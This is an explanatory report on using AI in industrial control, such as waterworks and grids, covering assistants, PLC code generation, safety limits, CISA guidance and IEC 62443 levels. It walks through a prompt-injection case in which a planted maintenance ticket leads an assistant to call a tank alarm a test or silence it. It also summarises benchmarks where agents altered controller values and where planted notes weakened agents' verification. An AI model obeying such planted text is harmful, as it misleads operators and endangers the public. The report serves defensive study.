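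Ordinary software turns the control program into a map and runs one of eight fixed searches on it. The language model only helps choose the search and then explains the result. At one plant, the map has 221,406 points across seven controllers. In an earlier version, the model planned its own searches and sometimes answered without looking anything up. On 40 test questions, each asked three times, the version with fixed searches scored 94% for correctness and the earlier version scored 85%. Another language model graded the answers. Fu and Gabriel did not measure whether the assistant helps operators respond faster.

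Other assistants search manuals, write PLC programs, turn technicians' notes into work orders or rank alarms, as EPRI's aLLarMa does. CISA and its partners expect vendors to offer devices whose AI can change how equipment is controlled. So far, most published research on agents that change settings has been done in simulators and laboratories.

### How planted text becomes an action

Suppose the waterworks has an assistant that reads maintenance tickets, and an attacker has stolen a contractor's password for the ticket system.

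1. The attacker files a ticket about a noisy pump. It includes a sentence telling the assistant to treat the tank's high-level alarm as a test.
2. The next day the alarm sounds, and an operator asks the assistant why.
3. The assistant's software searches for related records, finds the ticket and passes its text to the model along with the operator's question.
4. The model receives the question and the ticket as one stream of text. Its training helps it tell instructions from information, but nothing guarantees that it will, and it follows the sentence in the ticket.
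5. The assistant tells the operator that the alarm is a test. If it can call tools, it might also silence the alarm or raise the set point.

This is a prompt injection, and the attacker carried it out without touching the sensors, the PLC or the model. A supplier's bulletin or a log entry could also carry the injected text.

The attacker could also lie in a ticket instead of giving an instruction, for example by writing that the level sensor has read 20 cm too high since its last service. A model that ignores every command in a ticket could still treat this as true, because tickets are meant for reporting faults.

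### What the assistant is allowed to do

The same ticket has different effects depending on the assistant's permissions.

| Access | What the ticket could cause | What could still prevent an overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | A false explanation of the alarm | The operator doubts it and checks the tank |
| Draft with approval | A plausible request to raise the set point | The operator rejects the request |
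| Direct write | A higher set point or a silenced alarm | Limits in the PLC, or the float switch that cuts the pump |

Read-only access is safe only if the connection itself blocks changes. An instruction telling the model not to change anything is much weaker, because an attacker can plant text that contradicts it.

An agent that can read data from a PLC may also be able to write to it. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, connected agents to four commercial PLCs that controlled simulated processes, and gave the agents harmful goals. Across five models and 240 attempts, the agents read valid data from a controller in 142 attempts and changed a value in 141 of those. They kept the process in a harmful state for the required time in 75 of the 240 attempts (31%). GPT 5.5 did so in 38 of its 48 attempts.

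The agents in this study played the attacker, and the researchers deliberately left the controllers writable. But if a plant gives its own assistant a similar connection just to read a water level, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the assistant change that level. With more detailed process data, the agents' success rate after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64% in a matched comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest keeping detailed monitoring data separate from permission to write.

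If an agent needs to make changes, the plant can tie each one to a record that the agent cannot edit. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, includes already approved changes, where the agent's action must match the approved device, configuration, time window and request number. At the waterworks, a rule like this would stop a ticket about a noisy pump from authorising a new set point for the tank.

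Checking only that an agent finished its assigned task can miss an attack, because the agent may have carried out the attacker's goal as well. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of robots directed by language models, 12.5% of runs ended with both the legitimate task and the attacker's goal complete.

### Experiments with planted text

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested the step from a maintenance note to a work order, along with five other kinds of industrial paperwork. In 3,000 trials on five models, 65% of the attacks succeeded overall, and 64% succeeded for work orders. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 57% when the planted text was in a source document, as in the ticket example, and 73% when it was at the end of the prompt.

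Success rates varied widely between models. Attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, 56% against GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and 11% against a Claude Sonnet model. The Claude model never obeyed an instruction to abandon its task, but it accepted false information in 45% of trials. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of text planted in security logs, similarly found that widely used models now resist most direct injections. Plausible false information is the more lasting problem, and Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts against more than one source. Their test counted an attack as successful if the expected text appeared in the document, and did not examine whether a technician would have acted on it.

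Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, measured harm to a simulated plant instead. Five copies of a language model played the crew of a nuclear control room, while an attacker sent up to ten messages posing as, for example, a manager, a regulator or a supplier. An attack succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function. The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models:

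| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% |

Fifty attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. A group of different models might therefore be harder to fool if any one of them could veto an action. An attacker might respond by targeting the weakest model.

Extra safeguards had inconsistent effects. In one set-up with 72 sessions per model, turning on ten protective rules cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 18.1% to 1.4% but raised it against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the rules work only when a model states its actions in a form the software can recognise. They caution that the largest differences come from a single run. The simulator is also simplified and text-based, and all four models are much weaker than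 the best available in late 2026.

### Attacks and ordinary errors in one test

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested newer models as agents on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. The agents decided whether the installations could export more power without pushing the voltage above its limit. They could run a model of the grid, read customers' meters and try out part of a change before approving, reducing or rejecting the request to export more.

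In some cases, an attacker falsified the data from the solar installations, sometimes adding a note that verification was unnecessary. In other cases, a record mistakenly listed an installation on the wrong phase (one of the grid's three sets of wires). The table shows how many unsafe requests ended with the voltage over its limit.

| Condition | Unsafe requests per model | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
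|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: false data | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack: false data and planted note | 29 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary error: wrong phase | 23 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Same error, with checking rules in the prompt | 23 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Same error, with an enforced outside check | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A simple script that trusted the grid estimate approved every unsafe request in both attack conditions. The agents did much better because they usually chose to compare the estimate with customers' meters. The planted note worked by weakening these checks. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place.

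Ordinary errors caused violations at least as often as the planted note did, though the numbers are too small for a firm comparison. Writing the checking rules into the prompt did not clearly help. An outside check that the agents could not overrule prevented seven of the eight violations in the note and wrong-phase conditions.

In a follow-up, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet a similar check as a tool. They used it in at least 93% of cases even when it was optional, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Almost all the remaining violations were actions that the check had wrongly approved. An outside check's reliability therefore depends on the accuracy of its data and records. *TwinGridShield* (2026), which tests an agent's proposed actions on a simulated grid before releasing them, had the same weakness. According to Xia, it accepted 30% of unsafe actions when its records overstated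 power-line capacity by 20%.

*SiLR* (2026) reports better results for energy agents whose actions pass through a verifier. One attack impersonated an operator and pushed for an aggressive set point. None of 60 attacks succeeded, so the true success rate is probably below 6%. The verifier rejected many more proposals under prompt injection, which suggests the injected text influenced the agent and the verifier stopped the resulting actions.

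### PLC code written by AI

An AI-written control program can be wrong without anyone attacking it. A PLC runs its control loop in short cycles called scans and updates its outputs at the end of each one. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write programs for 301 tasks, then compared each program's outputs with those of a correct program after every scan.

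Of 9,632 attempts, 84% produced code that compiled and 72% produced code that also behaved correctly, so about one in seven programs that compiled still failed. When the models wrote code without extra testing or repair, the success rate fell with program length, from 87% for tasks whose correct program had at most 20 lines to 49% for those with more than 80.

Some errors are easy to miss because they last only a few scans. One program was supposed to shift four stored values by one place, but it copied them in the wrong order, so the new value overwrote all four. The outputs were wrong for two scans until a reset corrected them. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of 157 faulty programs in one part of the study. At a waterworks, a brief wrong output might not affect a heavy valve, but it could trip a pump or clear an alarm.

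Chen and colleagues raised the success rate from 75% to 83% by having the models write several versions of each program, repair those that did not compile and choose one using tests that a model had written. *PLCWorld* (2026) runs AI-written programs against a simulated plant and scores safety violations separately from success at the task, since a program could fill a tank as requested and still damage the pump.

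No one appears to have published a test of whether AI-written PLC code is easier to attack than code written by engineers, or a measurement of how often planted text can get a harmful change into such code. An attacker could plant text in any of the specifications, library documentation and old programs that a coding assistant reads. The results on ordinary errors suggest that a deliberate flaw could pass a normal test if it appeared only under rare conditions. Chen and colleagues could detect brief errors because they had a correct program for comparison, which a plant commissioning new code does not have.

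Code that behaves correctly can also be insecure. A program might control the tank correctly in every test but still accept a set point above the rim. An engineer reviewing AI-written code therefore needs to test values that normal operation would never produce and confirm that the program has not weakened any alarm or shutdown function.

### The dispute over safety decisions

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their main reason is reliability, since a model can produce a plausible but false answer. They are cautious about AI that directly controls equipment for the further reason that a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

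The case for supervised use is that a model can save experts' time without making the decision. Fu and Gabriel illustrate this with a replay of an October 2025 trip, in which the assistant traced the alarm to a mismatch between a valve's commanded and measured positions. A separate analysis of historian data then showed that the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved. An engineer can verify this by comparing the two signals on a chart.

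These positions are compatible, because the agencies accept AI that supports operators' decisions and the GE Vernova assistant only advises. It is harder to determine when advice becomes a safety decision. Explaining why a turbine tripped is advice. If the assistant adds that the turbine is safe to restart and the engineer has no other way to tell, the model has in effect made the decision, even though a person restarts the turbine. The same applies if it tells an operator that a high-level alarm is only a test.

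Better models weaken the reliability argument but do not remove it. In Xia's experiment, the agents caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests with false data and no planted note. With that sample size, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.1%. By the same calculation, showing that a safety function fails no more than once in 1,000 demands would take about 3,700 unsafe requests without a failure. Even that would not prove the agents reliable against an attacker, who looks for cases the test left out.

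Those agents caught false data that a conventional automatic check missed, which is a good reason to use them as an extra source of warnings. However, they were cautious and released only 68% to 76% of the solar power that was safe to release. At the waterworks, the evidence supports an assistant that can recommend stopping the pump, but not one that can overrule the float switch.

US agencies issued more guidance on agents in October 2026, all of it voluntary. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents. In a separate document, federal agencies urged developers of the most advanced models to strengthen the isolated environments in which they test those models (CyberScoop, *Federal agencies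 recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). The joint guidance of December 2025 is more directly useful to a plant deciding where to allow a language model.

### Human approval when alarms pile up

CISA and its partners want a human in the loop, but they also warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error. No published study appears to measure how well operators judge a language model's proposals during a flood of alarms. NRT-Bench simulates the human approver with a simple rule-based program, so its results are weak evidence of how people would perform.

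Suppose an operator at the waterworks needs three minutes to check a proposal properly, by looking at recent readings, comparing a second sensor and perhaps calling someone on site. On a quiet night, checking four proposals an hour takes 12 minutes. If a power dip stops several pumps and the assistant makes 40 proposals in an hour, checking them all would take two hours. If the operator checked 20 at random in that hour and approved the rest unread, a harmful proposal would have an even chance of getting through. An attacker could exploit this by waiting for a storm or deliberately setting off the alarms.

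More time would not help an operator who checks the agent's proposal against the same false data the agent used. Xia measured this effect with automatic checks. When an attacker falsified the solar data, a conventional check that relied on the same grid estimate as the agent approved 95% of unsafe requests. A second check, which added readings from up to four customer meters and a small trial of the requested change, approved 3.1% but also rejected 22% of safe requests. It approved 20% of unsafe requests when attacks were designed to beat it.

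Human approval of an assistant's proposals is more useful if each proposal comes with a reading from an independent source, such as the outlet flow meter when the proposal concerns a tank's level. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output with other sensors or their own senses. They also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity. If the assistant uses an operator's account, investigators may not be able to tell whether the operator or the assistant changed a set point.

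The plant also has to decide what happens when nobody responds to a proposal. If the proposal takes effect after five minutes without an objection, a busy operator has approved it by doing nothing. If it expires, the pump keeps its old setting, and the PLC and float switch continue to protect the tank. Expiry is the better default for most changes, but a plant can make an exception for actions that only move equipment towards a known safe state.

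## Limiting the damage a compromised AI component can do

Suppose the waterworks uses a model to decide how much chlorine to add, and an attacker gains full control of the model. The attacker can send any command the model can send, at any time. Before installing such a model, an engineer can ask whether such an attack would leave people drinking dangerous water. If so, the plant's safety depends on nobody ever compromising the model. The experiments on false readings, poisoned data and planted text give little reason to count on that. A better design relies on equipment that an attacker can't control through the model.

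### What the model can reach

A model that only forecasts next month's chlorine use needs the plant's readings but doesn't need to send anything back. For such cases, CISA and its partners recommend a push-based design, in which equipment inside the OT network sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to that network. They suggest sending only the values or summaries the model needs, through an intermediate store that staff can audit.

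A push-based connection may still carry replies, which an attacker could exploit. A data diode prevents this with hardware that passes data in only one direction. An attacker who breaks into the forecasting system can still read everything the plant sends it. The forecast also has to return to the plant by another route. If an operator reads it on an office computer and types in a new setting, a false forecast can still affect the pumps.

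A model that directly adjusts the chlorine pump has to send commands, so a diode cannot isolate it. The plant can instead apply least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its job requires. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The chlorine model could then read the flow and the chlorine level but write only the requested dose. An attacker who controlled the model could not use it to raise the dose limits, silence an alarm or start another pump.

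Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments are fully isolated, as Kovacs reported. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, argues that some old systems can't be isolated without serious operational problems. He considers the usual advice good but 15 or 20 years late, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security*. Where a plant can't change the old equipment, CISA's zero trust guide recommends putting protections around it, such as separate monitoring or physical safeguards.

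### A limit on chlorine commands

The chlorine model normally requests a dose of 1.0 mg/L. Suppose its requests go to a separate controller, which keeps the dose between 0.8 and 1.4 mg/L and changes it by at most 0.05 mg/L a minute. Each minute, the controller calculates:

target = min(1.4, max(0.8, request))

new dose = old dose + min(0.05, max(−0.05, target − old dose))

If the attacker requests 10 mg/L, the target is capped at 1.4 mg/L. The dose rises to 1.05 mg/L after one minute, reaches 1.4 mg/L after eight, and stays there. If the attacker requests no chlorine, the dose falls to 0.8 mg/L in four minutes.

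The range limits the final dose, while the rate limit gives the staff time to respond. They need an alarm to use that time. The controller can raise one at the first request for 10 mg/L, since a model working correctly should not make that request. The controller could also disconnect the model after several such requests and return the dose to 1.0 mg/L.

The controller does much less against other attacks:

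| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Model requests 10 mg/L | 1.4 mg/L after 8 minutes |
| Model requests 0 mg/L | 0.8 mg/L after 4 minutes |
| Model requests 0.8 mg/L on a day when dirty river water needs 1.3 | Poorly disinfected water and no alarm |
| Model alternates between requests for 0.8 and 1.4 mg/L | The dose swings back and forth, taking 12 minutes each way |
| Chlorine sensor reads half the true value | 2.0 mg/L in the water when the model requests 1.0 |
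| False sensor and a request for 1.4 mg/L | 2.8 mg/L in the water |
| Attacker rewrites the controller's limits | Any dose the pump can deliver |

The dirty-water attack works because the range of allowed doses has to cover all water conditions, so on any given day it includes doses that are wrong. Engineers could narrow the range to 0.95 to 1.05 mg/L, but then the model could adjust the dose so little that it would hardly be worth having. They could also calculate a new range each day from the water's cloudiness and temperature, but that would give the attacker more sensor readings to falsify.

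The false sensor reading defeats the limits if the controller runs the pump until the sensor shows the requested chlorine level. Every number the controller checks is then within bounds, even though the water contains twice as much chlorine as it should.

An attacker who can rewrite the controller's logic doesn't need to go through the model. The Iranian-affiliated group that attacked US plants in 2026 did something similar at one site, adding logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. The waterworks should therefore keep the limits on a device that the model's account cannot reprogram. CISA recommends requiring a second proof of identity for changes to the logic of critical systems, and notes that plants often use physical access for this. If the controller had a key switch, a remote intruder would need someone on site to change its logic. A smaller pump would also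 limit the damage, because no software can make it deliver more than its maximum.

Strict limits can also block a necessary action. If sewage entered the supply, the right dose might be above 1.4 mg/L, and an operator would need a way to exceed the limit quickly. CISA's guide treats emergency access as essential, with documented procedures, short-lived accounts and strict auditing.

### Independent sensors and physical checks

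To catch a false chlorine reading, the waterworks needs a measurement that the attacker doesn't control. A second sensor on the same PLC would add little protection if the attacker controls that PLC. A technician with a hand-held test kit is much harder to deceive remotely, but may take a sample only once a shift. CISA and its partners also suggest vibration sensors and voltage readings.

The plant can also use conservation of mass to check the readings. At a flow of 1,000 litres a minute, a dose of 1.0 mg/L uses 60 grams of chlorine an hour, and the highest permitted dose uses 84. The false sensor raises consumption to 120 grams an hour. A scale under the chlorine supply, with an alarm that sounds when the weight falls by more than 100 grams an hour, would detect this even if every reading on the operator's screen looked normal.

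This check can also miss an attack, because an attacker could hold the dose at 1.6 mg/L and use only 96 grams of chlorine an hour, too little to trigger the alarm. In practice it would miss larger doses too, because some chlorine reacts with impurities before the water reaches the sensor, and the engineers would have to set the alarm higher to allow for this. The check also fails if the attacker can falsify readings from the scale or the flow meter.

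CISA's zero trust guide calls this approach specification-based detection, in which engineers define valid behaviour in advance. The alternative, an anomaly detector, needs a learning period that covers all the ways the plant operates. An attacker cannot shift the mass-balance rule by poisoning training data, because the rule is not learned from data, but engineers have to think of each rule themselves.

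### A separate safety system

The waterworks could also fit a second chlorine sensor, wired directly to a relay that cuts power to the dosing pump when chlorine exceeds 2 mg/L. If this circuit takes no commands from the model or the main controller, it would stop both the 2.8 mg/L attack in the table and an overdose caused by a rewritten limiter.

Shutting off the chlorine pump does not help when the water has too little chlorine. To keep poorly disinfected water from reaching customers, the plant would have to stop the water supply, which could leave homes and fire hydrants without water. A full storage tank gives operators a few hours to find another solution. Other processes have the same problem when no single state is safe in every situation, because a simple relay cannot determine which of two harms is less serious.

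Attackers can also target the safety system. CISA cites Trisis, malware built to attack safety systems, as a past example of attackers' abilities, and recommends separating safety systems from ordinary control. If a plant finds an intruder on its safety network, CISA's guide says that shutting down may limit the harm to lost money. The guide says the plant might reasonably keep running if the compromised machine is instead an engineering computer that is already disconnected. Plants should make the same kind of decision in advance for AI components. For example, a plant might keep running with a compromised forecasting tool switched off, but stop if the intruder had also reached the relay.

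### The joint guidance of December 2025

Most of these measures appear in the guidance that CISA published with the NSA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The nine agencies address operators of critical infrastructure, and their advice is voluntary. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and has four principles:

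| Principle | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how models fail, agree who is responsible from design to maintenance, and train staff to check outputs and work without the model |
| Consider AI use in OT | Ask whether an established tool would do the job, control where plant data goes, and get details of built-in AI from vendors |
| Establish governance and assurance | Assign responsibilities, audit the system, test it away from live equipment, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control |
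| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | List AI components and everything that relies on them, log inputs and outputs, define safe operating bounds, and plan how to bypass a failed model |

The advice to consider simpler tools could prevent more harm than any safeguard, because attackers can't compromise a model that the plant doesn't have. NSA (2025) recommends using AI only when it has clear benefits that outweigh the risks. For the chlorine plant, that means estimating how much money the model would save, or how much it would improve water quality, compared with a fixed dose of 1.0 mg/L. If the gain is small, securing the model may cost more than the model saves.

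The agencies recommend testing in stages. Staff can start with a rough simulation, which allows quick changes, and later connect the model to real hardware that isn't running the plant. The model should go into production for further tests only after these stages. Tests of the chlorine model could include a deliberate request for 10 mg/L, to confirm that the separate controller limits the dose and raises an alarm.

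The push-based design fits AI that observes or advises better than AI that acts. For AI that acts, the agencies recommend limiting what it can control without a person in the loop, setting safe operating bounds, and having a fallback. They give no method for choosing the bounds, so an operator has to work out a range such as 0.8 to 1.4 mg/L from knowledge of the plant. They also give no measurements of how much any of these safeguards reduces harm.

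The guidance includes a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example's goals include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and it requires false alarms to be "rare" without giving a figure. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. More damage could result if the model missed a failing generator or an attacker hid the failure, so an operator who copied the example would omit the most important case.

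The agencies also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. They leave open whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for OT.

### How zero trust applies

Under zero trust, being inside the network is not enough to gain access. The system checks each request against the user's identity, the context and the risk, and its designers assume that an intruder is already present. On 29 April 2026, CISA and four other US departments and agencies published a guide to applying zero trust in OT, written mainly for US government organisations but usable by others. The guide covers OT in general, but assuming that an intruder is already present is close to asking what happens when an attacker controls the model.

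CISA and its co-authors advise designing each network segment to keep its critical functions running with little outside help. If the chlorine model runs on a supplier's cloud servers, for example, the dosing controller should keep working safely when the connection fails or when staff cut it during an attack.

The guide also recommends that suppliers connect through a jump host, a closely monitored computer that serves as the only entry point for remote users, and that their access last only for an agreed maintenance period. A supplier could then update its model during that period, but someone who stole the supplier's password could not use it to log in after the period ended.

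The guide warns that applying office-style zero trust across OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Most OT networks have no authentication or encryption, and extra checks can delay time-sensitive messages. The guide generally recommends digital signatures over encryption, partly because signed messages can be left unencrypted, so devices can still read them if a certificate expires.

Zero trust also cannot determine whether a command is sensible. When the compromised chlorine model requests 10 mg/L, it passes every identity check because it uses the right account and connection and has permission to write that value. Zero trust keeps the attacker from spreading to other equipment, while the dose limit prevents the excessive dose.

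### Defences inside the model

Engineers can also try to make the model harder to fool. They can train it on examples of attacks (adversarial training), compare several models (an ensemble), filter suspicious inputs, or check its data and behaviour whenever they retrain it. Experiments on detectors and forecasting models show real gains, but some of these defences do much worse when the attack changes:

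| Defence | Gain | Cost | When the attack changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks on a power grid (Liu and colleagues) | Four of five detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.989 | Needs examples of attacks | The same four scored zero on a new kind of false data |
| Two detectors instead of one (Kravchik and colleagues) | The attacker needed 62 poisoned sequences, compared with 5 or 8 for a single detector | A second model to run and maintain | The attacker still succeeded |
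| Filtering training data for hidden triggers (Obioma and colleagues) | Cut one attack's effect by 98% | Raised forecasting error by 4.4% on one clean dataset | Cut the effect by only 9% when the attacker poisoned a single channel |

The grid detectors were trained only on ordinary false data, which is not adversarial training in the strict sense. Adversarial training helped the detectors that Anthi and colleagues tested, but detectors trained that way could also miss unfamiliar attacks.

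Larger ensembles, such as the pool of networks that Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor tested, may do better than two detectors, but a small waterworks would struggle to train and update one. An attacker with a good copy of the pool could also test attacks on the copy and use one that it missed. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often such an attacker would be caught.

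Filters on live inputs have similar trade-offs. The filter Shi and colleagues built for demand forecasts could mistake a real surge in demand for bad data and alter it. The protective rules in NRT-Bench helped one language model but made another easier to attack.

Retraining checks are probably the best value for a small plant. Engineers can keep a fixed set of trusted test data, including recorded faults, and test each new version of the model on it before release. This check would have revealed the damage in the contamination tests by Ozbek and colleagues, where 1% of mislabelled attack records halved the best detector's F1 score. The check would miss a hidden trigger, so the plant should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

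Defences inside the model make a successful attack less likely. If an attack succeeds anyway, the dose limit restricts the harm it can do. As long as the sensor and the separate controller are sound, the dose stays at or below 1.4 mg/L however the attacker manipulates the model. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore set output limits first for a model that sends commands.

An anomaly detector's most dangerous failure is a missed alarm, which limits on commands cannot correct. Defences inside the model and independent checks, such as the chlorine scale, therefore matter more for detectors.

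### Falling back to conventional or manual control

CISA and its partners recommend being able to fall back from AI to either conventional automation or manual control. For example, if the AI model that sets a waterworks' chlorine dose fails, the programmable logic controller (PLC) can return to the fixed dose of 1.0 mg/L it used before the model was installed, so staff don't have to turn valves by hand. For this to work, the conventional program has to remain installed and someone has to keep its settings up to date. If the waterworks has since switched to a river that needs 1.3 mg/L, the old setting would leave the water poorly disinfected.

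Fallback also depends on someone noticing the attack. The SANS Institute's 2026 survey of industrial security found that only 41% of incidents were detected within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the previous two years. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that specialised OT monitoring tools detected 38% of incidents and human operators noticed 20%. The chlorine controller applies its limits within a minute, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack.

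If an attacker has also disabled the central control system, workers may have to run the plant manually. Workers in Braham did this after the July attack, but their plant was small and only one pump had stopped. A refinery would be harder to run this way because operators would have far more valves to control and much less time to act.

The survey, which SANS (2026) presented on 10 November, asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control. Of the respondents, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, as Zorz reported, and 40% did not know. Excluding those who did not know, one in four said they were fully capable.

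The "don't know" group may be large partly because of who took part. Hinton describes the respondents as security professionals, and the four most common jobs in the previous year's survey were all in security (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*). A security analyst may not know what a shift supervisor can do by hand. Seven vendors sponsored the 2026 survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks and could benefit from worrying results. The question was also about something much harder than switching off one AI component, so more than 15% of plants could probably manage without their AI.

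Still, 48 hours is an easy test. In 42% of the ransomware incidents in the survey, the facility or an affected system was down for more than a week, including 11% in which it was down for one to three months. When SANS asked how quickly respondents could restore their most critical facility after an attack that required manual operation or a full rebuild, 27% said within a day. The share was 46% among organisations that tested their plans every year and included control systems in their wider continuity planning. Testing may not explain the difference, because well-funded organisations may both test more and have more spare equipment. The answers are also estimates, and Hinton cites research by the company Cohesity in which real recoveries took about twice as long as planned.

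In its 2023 survey, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an attack, but the question didn't cover how long they could keep going that way. Regular testing of OT recovery plans hasn't become more common recently. In 2025, 32% of respondents tested their plans every year and 16% had never formally tested them. In 2026, the figures were 29% and 16%.

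The people who would run the plant manually during an attack are often not required to attend incident drills. In SANS's smaller survey of security leaders, 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time if attackers fully compromised the office network, but only 58% said their drills required plant managers and frontline operators to attend. Experience is also concentrated in a few people. Among practitioners, 68% said that losing one or two key colleagues would delay the response or put it at severe risk.

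Jason Christopher, who wrote the SANS report, said that "an untested assumption is not a capability." The waterworks could test its own assumption by switching off the chlorine model for a planned shift and running on the fixed dose. It could then repeat the exercise without the central control system, using hand-held chlorine tests, and record how long the staff on duty could keep the water safe.

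## How required security rises with criticality

A small waterworks can't protect every device against a foreign intelligence service, and for most devices trying would waste money. Engineers and lawmakers therefore require more protection for more critical systems, meaning those whose failure would do more harm. Engineers commonly use the standard IEC 62443 to rate the parts of a plant. The EU's NIS2 Directive rates operators, and the North American grid rules rate individual control systems.

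### From a plant to a target level

IEC 62443 is a family of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation (ISA). In the part on risk assessment, ISA (2020) warns that "there is no simple recipe", because plants face different risks and their owners differ in how much risk they will accept. The process has six main steps:

1. The owner decides what the assessment covers, such as everything that treats and pumps the water.
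2. Engineers divide the equipment into zones, which are groups with the same security needs. They also identify the conduits, which are the groups of communication channels that connect zones.
3. For each zone and conduit, they estimate how much harm an attack could do and how likely it is.
4. They set a target level (SL-T), the protection that the zone or conduit needs.
5. They compare the target with the capability level (SL-C) of the available equipment, which is the protection it can provide if staff configure it properly.
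6. After installation, they check that the achieved level (SL-A) is at least as high as the target, as described in Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*.

*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) recommends putting the strongest controls in the conduits, so that an intruder in the office network cannot easily reach the control room. The security level a device achieves can be far below the level it is capable of. Some of the controllers that attackers took over in July 2026 still had default passwords, and a controller like that may be capable of much better protection than it provides.

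The four security levels describe the attacker a zone should withstand:

| Level | Means | Resources | Skill | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific to industrial control | High |

Level 1 offers little protection against deliberate attacks, so the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends level 2 as the minimum. The institute created a certification programme for products that meet the standard, so it has an interest in higher requirements, but the July attacks support its argument. Trying a default password is a deliberate attack by simple means, which level 1 does not cover.

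The IEC explains that a zone's security level is a list of seven numbers, one for each of the standard's foundational requirements, so a single number is a simplification. A zone that holds no secrets might need level 3 for most requirements but only level 1, or nothing, for confidentiality.

### One model with two uses

Suppose the waterworks has a model that predicts how much chlorine the dosing pump should use from the water's flow, cloudiness and temperature. At first the staff use it only for maintenance. If the pump has to work harder than predicted to deliver the same amount, it is probably wearing out, and the model flags it for service. A year later, the manager connects the model to the dosing controller, so that the same prediction sets the dose.

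The engineers score harm from 1 to 5 and likelihood from 1 to 3, then multiply the two scores. These scales and the cut-offs below are illustrative, and ISA presents its own risk matrix and scales only as examples.

If an attacker corrupts the maintenance advice, the pump may break down and a spare will take over. The engineers give this a harm score of 2 and a likelihood of 2, for a risk of 4. If an attacker corrupts the dose, thousands of people may drink unsafe water. This has a harm score of 5 and the same likelihood, for a risk of 10. The waterworks uses level 1 for risks up to 4, level 2 for 5 to 9, and level 3 for 10 to 15, so the target is 1 for maintenance and 3 for the dose. It then follows the institute's advice and raises the maintenance target to 2.

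The engineers then adjust the target for each foundational requirement. The last column gives examples of extra controls from IEC 62443-3-3, which sets the standard's technical requirements for whole systems.

| Foundational requirement | Purpose | Maintenance | Dosing | Example of what dosing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Verify who or what is connecting | 2 | 3 | A second proof of identity for people logging in from untrusted networks |
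| Use control | Limit what each account can do | 2 | 3 | A way for a supervisor to override restrictions in an emergency |
| System integrity | Prevent unauthorised changes | 2 | 3 | Cryptographic checks that nobody has altered a message |
| Data confidentiality | Keep data secret | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Restricted data flow | Limit traffic between zones | 2 | 3 | The ability to cut the zone off from other networks |
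| Timely response to events | Record and report problems | 2 | 3 | Logs that other software can collect and analyse |
| Resource availability | Keep the system working | 1 | 2 | Checks that backups work |

Availability needs only level 2 for dosing because the PLC can return to a fixed dose if the model stops. A plant with no such fallback would need a higher level.

If the old PLC cannot perform cryptographic checks, the IEC allows a compensating countermeasure, which is another protection that serves the same purpose. The waterworks could put a small security gateway in front of the PLC or run the cable through a locked duct.

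A target level still leaves much of the design open. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) points out that security levels "do not by themselves select a rule". Level 3 for use control requires strict permissions, but engineers still have to work out that the model should be able to write the requested dose and nothing else.

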